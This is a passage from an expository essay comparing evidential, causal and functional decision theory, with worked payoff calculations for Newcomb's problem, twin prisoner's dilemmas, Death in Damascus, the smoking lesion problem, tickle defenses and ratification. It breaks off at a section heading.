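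A functional agent who knows her strategy just as well still mostly one-boxes, because she evaluates a strategy by setting D, and the prediction changes with it. She values mostly one-boxing at $990,010 and mostly two-boxing at $10,990. So self-knowledge can make EDT agree with CDT instead of FDT, even if the boxes and the predictor stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly describe Jeffrey's ratification procedure as a way of building an evidential agent's beliefs that pushes her probability of one-boxing to zero.

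A causal agent can also agree with evidential decision theory because she is unsure whether she is the original or a copy inside the predictor. This agreement depends on her beliefs about who she is, not on knowing her strategy.

### The disputed assumption

*A Rationality Condition* shows how to do without exploration. Following a proposal by Jessica Taylor, Demski defines the expected value of an act with probability zero as the limit of its expected value as its probability approaches zero. The proof then covers agents who never randomize.

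Implementability is harder to defend, and Demski calls it the shakiest of the four assumptions. It fails whenever something besides the agent's strategy influences both her act and the outcome. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* describes a realistic case. A rational person knows that she sometimes fails to carry out her choices. If she thinks her slips depend on more than her beliefs, desires and deliberation, then knowing all three won't screen off her act from the other player's in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a tremor affects both prisoners at once. An agent who has firmly decided to cooperate would still take her own defection as a sign that the other prisoner had slipped too, so EDT and CDT would assign different values to defecting.

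Demski answers that such cases usually get the causal structure wrong. An agent who learned about her situation by trying different acts would see the supposed causes of her act vary with what she did, so she ought to treat them as effects. A commenter on the post objected by describing two copies of a deterministic agent, placed far apart with the same information. Their acts are perfectly correlated, but neither act can be an effect of the other. Demski replied that the agent should think of herself as controlling her copy through logical causation.

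This reply changes what the theorem is about. In the post, "CDT" means a causal theory that uses logical counterfactuals instead of physical ones, which is not Lewis's theory. If a predictor could foresee even what the randomizer picks, an agent who followed Demski's advice would treat the prediction as an effect of her act and would one-box. EDT and CDT would agree again, but only because CDT had adopted the kind of dependence that distinguishes FDT. I don't think the theorem gives a traditional causal theorist any reason to redraw the arrows in her causal graph.

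Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, gives a different reason, based on learning. Suppose an agent calls heads or tails against an opponent who sees her call before playing and always wins. She gets 0 every time, though each time the other call would have paid 1. A causal agent who can't foresee her own call may come to value each call at 1/2. If she is also offered 1/4 for not playing, she keeps turning it down and getting 0. An evidential agent knows that any call she makes will pay 0, so she takes the 1/4. Demski concludes that experience should not be able to systematically correct an agent's causal estimates, and that those estimates should match the evidential ones for acts she keeps performing.

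The restriction to acts she goes on performing matters because experience can't correct an estimate about an act she never tries. Demski concedes that EDT and CDT may therefore still recommend different acts. A follow-up post, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, argues that a causal agent whose estimates differ from the evidential ones is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she accepts one by one and that together guarantee her a loss. According to the post, only CDT is vulnerable in this way, but Demski is unsure how much weight such arguments deserve.

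### Conditional causal decision theory

A theory can also turn out to be evidential although its author built it out of causal notions. Edgington proposed weighting the value of each outcome *C* of an act *A* by the probability, on the assumption that the agent does *A*, that *A* brings *C* about:

Σ P(*A* brings about *C* | *A*) · U(*C*).

Mohajeri calls this conditional causal decision theory and argues that its values always equal those of evidential decision theory. If *A* happens and brings about *C*, then *C* happens, so the weight can't be greater than P(*C* | *A*). To show that it can't be smaller, Mohajeri describes outcomes finely enough that each includes something the act causes. In "short life with the joy of smoking", for example, smoking causes the joy even if a gene causes the short life. If causing part of an outcome counts as contributing to the whole, then whenever the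 agent smokes and this outcome occurs, smoking has helped to bring it about. The weight is therefore exactly P(*C* | *A*).

In the story where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, the theory then gives 5 for smoking and 8 for quitting, so the agent quits. Edgington wanted the opposite verdict. She calculated 11 for smoking and 0 for quitting, but she used only one component of each outcome. For smoking, she used the probability that smoking causes a short life, which is zero. Mohajeri points out that if she had used the probability that smoking causes a long life, which is also zero, smoking would have been worth 1. In correspondence with Mohajeri, Edgington agreed that her calculation did not average the outcomes properly.

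A defender of Edgington could reject the step from causing a part to causing the whole, since it treats smoking as a cause of a death it had nothing to do with. But Mohajeri has a second argument that does not need this step. The evidential weights add up to 1, and none of Edgington's weights can be greater than its evidential counterpart. If any of hers were smaller, they would add up to less than 1, and the result would no longer be a weighted average of the outcomes. Edgington could keep her verdict only by changing the formula, for instance by holding the probability of cancer fixed across the two acts, as an ordinary causal agent does.

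### Mixing the two values

Kment argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that the evidential value is right in some situations and the causal value in others. Which one is right depends on whether the facts that the agent's decision does not affect, including the past and the laws of nature, already determine what she will do.

The motivation comes from an example by Arif Ahmed. An agent must either raise her arm or keep it down, and each act is a bet on the proposition that the past and the laws together necessitate her keeping it down. Raising it pays $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Keeping it down pays $1 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. She is certain that determinism holds. If *p* is her probability for the proposition, her causal values in dollars are

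Raising: 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

Keeping down: *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

CDT therefore tells her to raise her arm, whatever *p* is. But she loses $1 if she raises it, because the proposition is then false, and wins $1 if she keeps it down, because the proposition is then true. According to Kment, the causal calculation goes wrong because it includes the $10 prize for raising her arm when the past and the laws require her to keep it down, an outcome she knows is impossible.

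Kment's remedy is to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the unaffected facts. The value of *A* is then

*w* · (evidential value of *A*, if the unaffected facts settle whether she does *A*) + (1 − *w*) · (causal value of *A*, if they do not),

where *w* is the agent's probability that the unaffected facts settle the matter, given that *A* is compatible with them. If she is certain that they do, she should follow EDT. If she is certain that they don't, she should follow CDT.

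So in Newcomb's problem she should one-box if she is sure that the unaffected facts determine her choice, and two-box if she is sure that they do not. Between these extremes the answer depends on the details of her beliefs. Suppose that the payoffs are the usual ones, that *w* is the same for both acts, and that the predictor is 99% accurate whichever she chooses. One-boxing then gains 979,000*w* dollars from the evidential part of the formula and loses 1,000(1 − *w*) from the causal part, so it is better when *w* is above about 0.1%. The usual case for two-boxing relies on a dominance principle, which favors an act that does better whatever the box contains. Kment accepts that this principle must then be restricted.

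A functional agent also one-boxes, but her reason doesn't depend on determinism. Even if she were sure that the past left her choice open, she would one-box as long as the predictor's forecast depended closely enough on the output of her decision function.

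## How predictors and copies separate functional from causal verdicts

Functional and causal agents can choose differently when the output of the agent's decision function matters beyond her own act, either because another agent computes the same function or because a predictor has modeled it.

### Playing against a copy

Yudkowsky and Soares state the prisoner's dilemma in dollars. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They reason in the same way and know it, but neither can influence the other. The agent's own payoffs are:

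| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A causal agent defects because defecting gains her $1,000 whatever her twin does, just as two-boxing does in Newcomb's problem. Her twin also defects, so each leaves with $1,000. A functional agent chooses the output of the function that she and her twin both compute. She cooperates because "cooperate" is worth $1,000,000 and "defect" is worth $1,000.

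A functional agent doesn't cooperate with everyone. If her opponent's choice doesn't depend on her function, she holds that choice fixed and defects, as a causal agent would. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) considers an intermediate case, in which two players' decisions match 80% of the time. Mutual cooperation pays each of them 7 and mutual defection 4, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator 1. For a functional agent, cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. With these payoffs, she cooperates as long as the decisions match more than 75% of the time.

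When agents reason similarly, functional and causal decision theory don't always differ so clearly. In another example from Yudkowsky and Soares, ten agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each voter receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If *p* is a causal agent's probability that the other nine vote, voting is worth $1,000,000*p* − $1,000 to her, so she votes if *p* is above 0.1%. She can therefore vote without already being convinced that the others will, contrary to what Yudkowsky and Soares say. Causal agents could all vote or all stay at home, depending on what they expect at the start, whereas in the twin prisoner's dilemma they would defect whatever they expected.

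### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by modeling the agent's reasoning, and is right with probability *r* whichever output it has to forecast. (A predictor who relied on something other than her reasoning would need separate treatment.) The functional values are

One-boxing: $1,000,000*r*

Two-boxing: $1,001,000(1 − *r*) + $1,000*r* = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*r*

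They are equal when 2,000,000*r* = 1,001,000, which gives *r* = 0.5005, the same threshold as for the evidential values. A functional agent one-boxes above this point and two-boxes below it. A causal agent two-boxes at every level of accuracy:

| Accuracy *r* | Functional value of one-boxing | Functional value of two-boxing | Causal advantage of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
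| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Even a predictor barely better than a coin toss can change what the agent does. Suppose the predictor models her correctly in a fraction *m* of cases and tosses a coin in the rest. Its accuracy is then (1 + *m*)/2, so an accuracy of 50.05% means that *m* is 0.1%. At that accuracy she breaks even by one-boxing, because she gives up a certain $1,000 for a one-in-a-thousand chance that a million dollars depends on her output.

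### Death in Damascus

A causal agent knows what to do in the problems so far, but not in a story that Gibbard and Harper made famous. Death meets a man in Damascus and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death is a perfect predictor who has already written down where he will go. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs her $1,000.

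| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

If *d* is her probability that Death goes to Damascus, her causal values are

Staying: $1,000,000(1 − *d*)

Fleeing: $1,000,000*d* − $1,000

Since Death predicts perfectly, *d* should equal her probability of staying. If she is sure she will stay, fleeing is worth $999,000 and staying is worth nothing. If she is sure she will flee, staying is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth −$1,000. In both cases, causal decision theory recommends the action she expects not to take.

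Levinstein and Soares describe a way out that James Joyce proposed. Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure that she will stay. Staying is then worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000. She takes herself to be rational, so this result makes her think it more likely that she will flee, and therefore more likely that Death will be in Aleppo. She recalculates with the new probabilities and continues until neither act looks better. This happens when

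1,000,000(1 − *d*) = 1,000,000*d* − 1,000,

so she ends up with a probability of 50.05% for staying and 49.95% for fleeing.

Joyce allows her to do either at that point. Levinstein and Soares read Frank Arntzenius as holding that the theory tells her only what to believe about her act. They have her toss a mental coin, weighted to match her probabilities, whose result Death can predict but she can't. In an earlier version of the paper, they defend this by saying that an agent who expects to stay 50.05% of the time ought to stay about that often, because otherwise her beliefs are badly calibrated. She then pays to flee almost half the time and always dies.

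A functional agent sees that Death's location depends on her output. Staying is worth $0 to her and fleeing is worth −$1,000, so she stays home for her last night.

On average, this saves her only about $500. Much more is at stake in a variant that Arif Ahmed devised. Before she leaves, someone offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy it but not how it will land, so if she lets it choose the city, she has a 50% chance of surviving. To a causal agent, the coin is worth the average of staying and fleeing, minus $1. This comes to $499,499 whatever *d* is. An average can't be higher than the better of the two acts, so she turns the coin down. At the equilibrium, staying and fleeing are worth $499,500 each. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500, which is correct if we count the $1,000 fare as money she starts with.)

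A functional agent also values buying the coin at $499,499, but she buys it because she values going without it at $0 at most. The causal agent values going without it at $499,500, even though she is certain that she will die if she does.

According to Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, most causal theorists would deny that CDT gets Ahmed's case wrong. Others have changed the theory. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that "causal decision theory" now names a family of theories that agree about Newcomb's problem but differ elsewhere, for example about problems in which whichever of two acts the predictor has foreseen is the better one, the reverse of Death in Damascus. In these problems, some versions follow EDT, some add up each act's payoffs and choose the act with the larger total, some permit either act, and Joyce's version makes the answer depend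 on the agent's initial probabilities. If we added up the payoffs in Death in Damascus, staying would win by $1,000,000 to $998,000, and the agent would not need to toss a coin. Levinstein and Soares concede that some other causal theory might also buy the random coin.

### Dominance

They therefore offer Death on Olympus, a case meant to be a problem for every standard causal theory. In this version, the agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Immortality is worth $1,000 to her, traveling to Aleppo is free, and if she dies on Olympus, she gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501.

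| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, the agent would do better in either city than on Mount Olympus. Both cities therefore dominate Olympus, meaning that with the rest of the world held fixed, they are sometimes better and never worse. A causal agent goes to one of the cities, and a functional agent goes to Olympus. Both meet Death where they go, but the causal agent gets nothing and the functional agent gets $500.

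I doubt this would trouble anyone who already two-boxes. One-boxing is also dominated, since two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, and two-boxers already know that one-boxers tend to end up richer. To persuade them, we would have to show a flaw in the dominance argument.

A dominance argument works only if the states in the table don't depend on the act. The student who used one to argue herself out of studying for her exam went wrong because passing depended on studying. Everyone agrees that her argument is bad, but causal and functional theorists disagree about which kind of dependence matters.

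Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply is that to hold everything fixed except the effects of the act is to suppose an act the way a causal theorist does. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They define a functional version of dominance, in which we change the output of the agent's function and hold the subjunctive dependencies fixed. Evidential theorists could define their own version too, so dominance can't be a neutral reason to prefer one theory.

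I think this succeeds as a rebuttal, but the functional version is less useful than the causal one. In Newcomb's problem, whether the predictor gets this case right does not depend on the agent's output, so her table is

| | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row dominates the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that switching to two-boxing makes the agent worse off if we hold fixed that the forecast is almost always right. This claim compares average payoffs, so it depends on the predictor's 99% accuracy, whereas the causal argument uses no probabilities. One-boxing dominates only if the predictor is perfect, because the second column then disappears.

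Two-boxing also has some intuitive support that doesn't come from a formula. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill says that if he knew what was in the opaque box and his child didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT. But suppose he knew only whether the forecast was right. In 99 cases out of 100 he would learn that it was, and he would then hope that she took one box. An informed well-wisher's hopes depend on which fact he knows, so the appeal to well-wishers doesn't settle the dispute either.

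In the twin prisoner's dilemma with a perfect copy, a causal agent comparing her options counts the $1,001,000 she would get by defecting while her twin cooperates, although she is certain that this won't happen. That is a reason to distrust her payoff table, even for someone who doesn't already accept FDT, and an evidential theorist can give the same reason. The objection is weaker when the predictor is fallible, because every outcome in the table is then possible.

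### Do functional agents earn more?

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather judge decision theories by how much utility their followers obtain. By that measure, functional agents do far better than causal agents in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists traditionally answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem could do this. For example, a predictor might pay only people who always choose the alphabetically first option, but that would not make always choosing it a good rule. They therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor pays anyone who predictably one-boxes, for whatever reason. They say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does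 worse than a rival theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit, however, that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a functional agent and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet a functional agent always loses, while a causal agent might not. A fairer comparison would be between the functional agent and a causal agent who faces a copy of a causal agent. But they know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

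Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the definition also leaves open what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. Causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. Among people facing a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more, and the same is true among people facing an empty one. Functional agents get more money overall because they face full boxes more often. So we have to decide whether to compare agents who face the same predictor or agents who face the same box contents, which is close to the original dispute.

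Schwarz also describes a problem, Procreation, in which he thinks functional agents plainly do worse than causal agents. An agent is deciding whether to have children, which she knows would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a good chance that she would never have existed, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. Suppose, for illustration, that a childless life is worth 10 to her, a life with children 2, and never existing 0. A functional agent has children if the output "don't" would carry more than an 80% chance of her never existing. A causal agent takes her existence as given, stays childless and gets 10 instead of 2.

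A commenter replied that the story is inconsistent. The first father in the line had no father whose choice mattered, so if every father reasoned this way, the first would have stayed childless and none of the others would exist. Schwarz answered that he meant the link between the choices to be only probable, which removes the contradiction. He added that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which functional agents do better here.

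A functional theorist can't easily dismiss Procreation as unfair because the outcome depends on what the father did, since the outcome of the twin prisoner's dilemma also depends on what the twin does. If the twin's choice counts as the agent's own behavior because both compute the same function, the father's choice should count too. A better response is to question which people the average should include. Functional agents who exist have worse lives than causal agents who exist, but an average that included people who were never born could come out differently. The functional agent also sets aside her knowledge that she exists, which raises the separate question of how she should treat observations.

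MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares keep changing how they measure a decision theory's success. Sometimes they discuss how much functional agents earn, sometimes the average payoff if someone faced one problem repeatedly, and sometimes what an agent would get in possible worlds other than her own. He thinks they most often ask which decision procedure would bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime, whereas CDT and EDT are theories of what makes an individual act right. The best procedure also depends on the agent's surroundings, since nobody would want their child to become a functional theorist in a world where functional theorists were burned at the stake.

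MacAskill suggests that a causal theorist can evaluate both acts and characters by their effects. If others can tell what an agent's character is, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though a cooperator is the right kind of person to be. This would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, because an agent who followed this advice would sometimes have to train herself to act wrongly. Some causal theorists accept that consequence.

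In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski proposes a more definite measure, which scores a whole policy by its expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem. He also thinks every problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it. By this standard, Procreation is incomplete until someone explains where the first father came from. Demski's measure settles what "earns more" means, but it scores policies, so a causal theorist who wants to know which act is right need not adopt it.

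Evidential theorists have long argued against CDT on the grounds that its followers earn less, and Weatherson shows that the same argument can be used against EDT. In his game, a coin lands and only the chooser sees it. She then says "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has predicted her strategy guesses how the coin fell. An evidential agent says "Up" after heads and "Down" after tails, which reveals the result to the demon, and she averages 42. An agent who follows Dmitri Gallow's causal theory always says "Up", which reveals nothing, and averages 127. Weatherson exempts Levinstein and Soares from this argument, though he thinks there are other arguments against their view. A functional agent would also say "Up" after tails, because she considers how her output for tails affects what the demon can infer after heads.

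### An evolutionary test

Topper tries to make the claim about earnings concrete by simulating a population in which agents using different theories compete. A typical run starts with about 10,000 agents, who meet in random pairs and play for about 100 rounds. Then 1% of them reproduce and 1% die, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% switch to a random type.

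The first game is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 1, 10 and 4. A third of the agents always defect, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. The defectors represent causal agents, who would defect in a one-off game whatever they knew about their opponent. Before choosing, each agent receives a 90% accurate signal of the other's type.

Topper reports that FDT performs well in classical games, and the settings of the first generation show how it can. A functional agent does best by cooperating when the signal indicates that her opponent is also a functional agent, and defecting otherwise. If all the functional agents do this, they average 6.8 per game, against 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. Their advantage comes from games with each other, in which they average 6.7, whereas two defectors get 4 each. This advantage depends on how common functional agents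 are. If they made up only 1% of the population, about 85% of the opponents who looked like functional agents would be something else, and a functional agent would do better to defect against opponents who looked like her.

A simulation like this can show that a disposition spreads under certain conditions, which causal theorists can accept. Schwarz grants that selfish functional agents often do better than selfish causal agents on average across a population, but says that average success is the wrong test of a decision theory. The signal also reveals an agent's type instead of her act, so opponents respond to how she decides. This fits poorly with Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of a fair problem.

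The design also does not show that the functional calculation caused the agents' success. Schwarz points out that a causal agent who cares as much about her twin's payoff as about her own will cooperate, because cooperating then dominates. If we replaced the functional agents with causal agents who cared in this way about anyone the signal identified as one of their own, they would cooperate in the same meetings and earn the same 6.8.

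## The smoking lesion problem

Evidential and functional agents make the same choices in Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma. The traditional example of a case where they choose differently is the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms (1980). An agent is deciding whether to smoke. In her world smoking is harmless, but smokers often die of lung cancer because an arterial lesion causes both. People with the lesion love smoking, and 99% of them develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. The agent can't observe or affect the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000, however long she lives, and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

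| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The story has a real precedent. When the link between smoking and cancer became widely known in the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene was responsible for both, as Schwarz recounts in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. They assumed that people who believed this would go on smoking. (A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, *Smoking Lesion*, recommends a version about the parasitic infection toxoplasmosis instead, so that readers don't have to pretend that smoking is harmless.)

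### The evidential and causal values

An evidential agent asks how likely cancer is given that she smokes, and how likely it is given that she refrains. Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Then the answers are 99% and 1%:

Refraining: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Smoking: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She therefore refrains, and she would do so even if smoking were much weaker evidence of the lesion. Let *s* be the probability that she has the lesion given that she smokes, and *r* the probability given that she refrains. The lesion raises the chance of cancer by 98 percentage points, so refraining is better by 980,000(*s* − *r*) − 1,000 dollars. Refraining therefore comes out ahead whenever *s* exceeds *r* by slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point.

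A causal agent assigns cancer the same probability *c* whether or not she smokes. Refraining is worth $1,000,000(1 − *c*) to her and smoking is worth $1,000 more, so she smokes.

The tobacco companies' theory that a common cause explains the link between smoking and cancer should not have reassured an evidential agent. Schwarz finds this odd because, if the agent cares about whether she gets cancer and not about whether she knows it, giving up smoking deprives her of a pleasure and only suppresses a piece of evidence.

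### Renaming the variables

The payoffs and the evidential values are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gibbard and Harper with the insight that the rest of the model carries over too, if we rename its variables:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion problem |
|---|---|
| Predisposition to two-box | Lesion |
| Predisposition to one-box | No lesion |
| Prediction of two-boxing | Cancer |
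| Prediction of one-boxing | No cancer |
| Empty box | Death |
| Full box | Survival |
| Two-boxing | Smoking |
| One-boxing | Refraining |

Chance takes the place of the predictor's occasional errors. One in a hundred people with the lesion does not get cancer, and one in a hundred without it does.

An evidential agent uses only the probabilities in the model, while a causal agent also uses the causal arrows. Renaming the variables changes neither, so an evidential agent who one-boxes must also refrain from smoking, and a causal agent who smokes must also two-box. Gibbard and Harper argued that these are the only consistent combinations for a rational agent.

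Causal theorists have used the parallel to argue against one-boxing. Refraining from smoking seems plainly irrational, because it can't remove the lesion. One-boxing can't put money in the box either, so they argue that it is also irrational and that the predictor simply rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this is a reasonable criticism of someone who one-boxes and refrains from smoking. But if agents faced the two problems repeatedly, those who one-boxed and smoked would do best on average, which suggests to Yudkowsky and Soares that the parallel leaves something out.

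### The precommitment test

In 2010 Yudkowsky proposed to illustrate the difference by offering a causal agent two binding commitments: one to one-box, which takes effect before the predictor makes its forecast, and one not to smoke, which takes effect before any cancer spreads.

She would accept the first commitment because it would raise the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, and her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000. She should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. She would reject the second because she would give up smoking, which she values at $1,000, without changing her chance of cancer. Since the same agent, using the same theory, accepts one commitment and rejects the other, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to the decision.

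A causal theorist can explain the result without giving up two-boxing. A commitment made before the forecast helps cause it, but the act itself comes too late to do so. No commitment against smoking, however early, would have prevented the lesion. The test shows that Newcomb's problem offers an earlier opportunity to influence the outcome and that the smoking problem doesn't. But getting from there to one-boxing requires the further premise that an agent ought to act as she would have committed herself to act. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this premise, and many causal theorists reject it.

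### The functional calculation

A functional agent needs a different graph here from the one she uses in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output of her decision function to her act and to the prediction, because the predictor worked out what she would conclude. Cancer depends on the lesion and on luck, not on a prediction of her decision, so in the new graph no arrow runs from her decision function to cancer.

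The graph still needs some care, because the lesion affects what the agent wants, and what she wants is an input to her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give her two possible utility functions. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion and −$1 if she doesn't. The lesion thus determines whether she runs decision function F₁ (with the lesion) or F₂ (without it), and she can't tell by introspection which one she is running.

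Suppose that she does have the lesion. Her calculation then uses the utility function that values smoking at $1,000, although she doesn't know this, and the node she sets is F₁. Let *p* be her probability that she has the lesion, and *q* her probability that F₂ outputs "smoke". The two values are

F₁ outputs "smoke": *p*($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*)($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

F₁ outputs "refrain": *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*)($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

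The $10,000 is the value of a 1% chance of survival, and the $990,000 is the value of a 99% chance. Setting F₁ does not change *p*, so the two lines differ only by the $1,000 in the first bracket, and smoking is better by *p* × $1,000. If *p* is one half and *q* is zero, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining is worth $500,000.

The advantage is smaller than the causal agent's $1,000 because the output of F₁ makes a difference only if F₁ is in control. The term with *q* looks strange, since it includes $1,000 for smoking in a scenario where the agent would dislike it, but it doesn't affect this comparison because it appears in both lines.

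Nothing in this graph lies upstream of F₁, so the agent's probability for the lesion would stay at *p* even if she *learned* that F₁ outputs "smoke" instead of setting it to "smoke". An agent who conditioned on the output of F₁ would therefore also smoke. Functional decision theory's verdict depends on replacing the physical act with the output of a particular function, not on intervening instead of conditioning.

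### The tickle defense

Evidential theorists can also justify smoking, using an argument philosophers call the tickle defense. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. If the agent notices this craving (the "tickle"), she already has evidence that she has the lesion, and she gets no further evidence from smoking. Suppose that people feel the craving if and only if they have the lesion. An agent who feels it gives cancer a probability of 99% whether or not she smokes. The evidential expected value of smoking is then $11,000, and that of refraining is $10,000.

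Not every common cause produces a craving, so the philosopher Ellery Eells looked for a tickle that a rational agent always has. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) reconstructs his argument. Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational person perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that she believes this about herself. If she also knows what her beliefs and desires are, she knows everything through which the cause could have influenced her. Given this knowledge, which Eells called a metatickle, her act gives her no further evidence about the cause. The lesion is then equally probable whether or not she smokes, so smoking is better by $1,000.

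The argument doesn't depend on the details of smoking, so it applies to Newcomb's problem too. The predictor must have relied on something about the agent that also influences her choice. If that influence runs through her beliefs and desires, and she knows them, taking one box is no longer evidence that the opaque box is full, so she takes both. Eells welcomed this result. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes the claim that EDT "will deliver correct prescriptions" to an agent who monitors her own deliberation in this way, and for Eells the correct prescriptions were those of CDT.

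Eells at first assumed that the effects of a common cause are independent of each other once the cause is given. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (online 2022), defended EDT without that assumption, arguing instead from the nature of rational deliberation. Their defense still leaves the gap that *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* identifies for agents who sometimes fail to do what they decide. If the lesion also made people light cigarettes absent-mindedly, an agent who knew her own mind perfectly could still get evidence that she has the lesion from finding a cigarette in her hand.

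### Ratification

Richard Jeffrey reached similar conclusions without relying on a common cause. On his view, an agent acts on the probabilities and desires she has at the end of deliberation. By then she knows what she has decided, and her decision has already given her whatever evidence the act could provide. She should therefore choose an act that still looks best assuming she has decided on it.

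To apply this to the smoking lesion, suppose that a decision to smoke is as good a sign of the lesion as smoking itself. For each possible decision, we hold the resulting probability of cancer fixed and compare the two acts:

| The agent has decided to | Probability of cancer | Value of refraining | Value of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 1% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Smoke | 99% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

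A decision to smoke is ratifiable, but a decision to refrain is not, because once she has decided to refrain, smoking looks better. With the variables renamed, the same table shows that two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem and one-boxing is not.

Skyrms showed that deliberation might not end with the agent knowing what she will do, as Jeffrey and Eells had both assumed it would. Suppose her probability of two-boxing rises whenever two-boxing has the higher evidential value and falls whenever one-boxing does. Suppose also that her act provides less evidence about the box as she becomes more certain of either choice, and none once she is certain. While she is undecided, her act is strong evidence, so one-boxing has the higher value and she moves toward it. As she nears certainty, the evidence weakens. With the usual payoffs, two-boxing has the higher value once the probability of a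 full box differs by less than 0.1 percentage points between the two acts, so she moves back. She ends up almost sure that she will one-box but never fully decides. If she starts out confident enough that she will two-box, she becomes certain of that instead.

In reply, Eells gave the agent a sense of urgency that pushes her out of indecision. Huttegger objects that this is a new decision theory, because how much of a hurry someone is in isn't part of EDT. He instead assumes that the evidence fades as deliberation goes on, no matter how undecided the agent still is, and never returns. Deliberation then nearly always ends in two-boxing. But once the act carries no evidence about the box, two-boxing is better by $1,000 on every theory considered here except FDT, so the model mostly shows what follows if the evidence does fade. The reason to think it fades is still Eells's claim about self-knowledge.

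That claim is easier to accept for the lesion than for the predictor. An evidential agent will smoke if she notices her craving, which she can do before she starts to deliberate. She will two-box only if she knows in advance what the predictor knew about the result of her deliberation. Knowing her beliefs and desires isn't enough, just as someone can know the numbers 6288 and 1048 without knowing their sum. Until she works out her choice, it remains evidence about what the predictor worked out. An evidential agent who feels her cravings but can't foresee her conclusions could therefore smoke *and* one-box. FDT recommends this combination, which Gibbard and Harper thought impossible.

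### A "badly confused" problem

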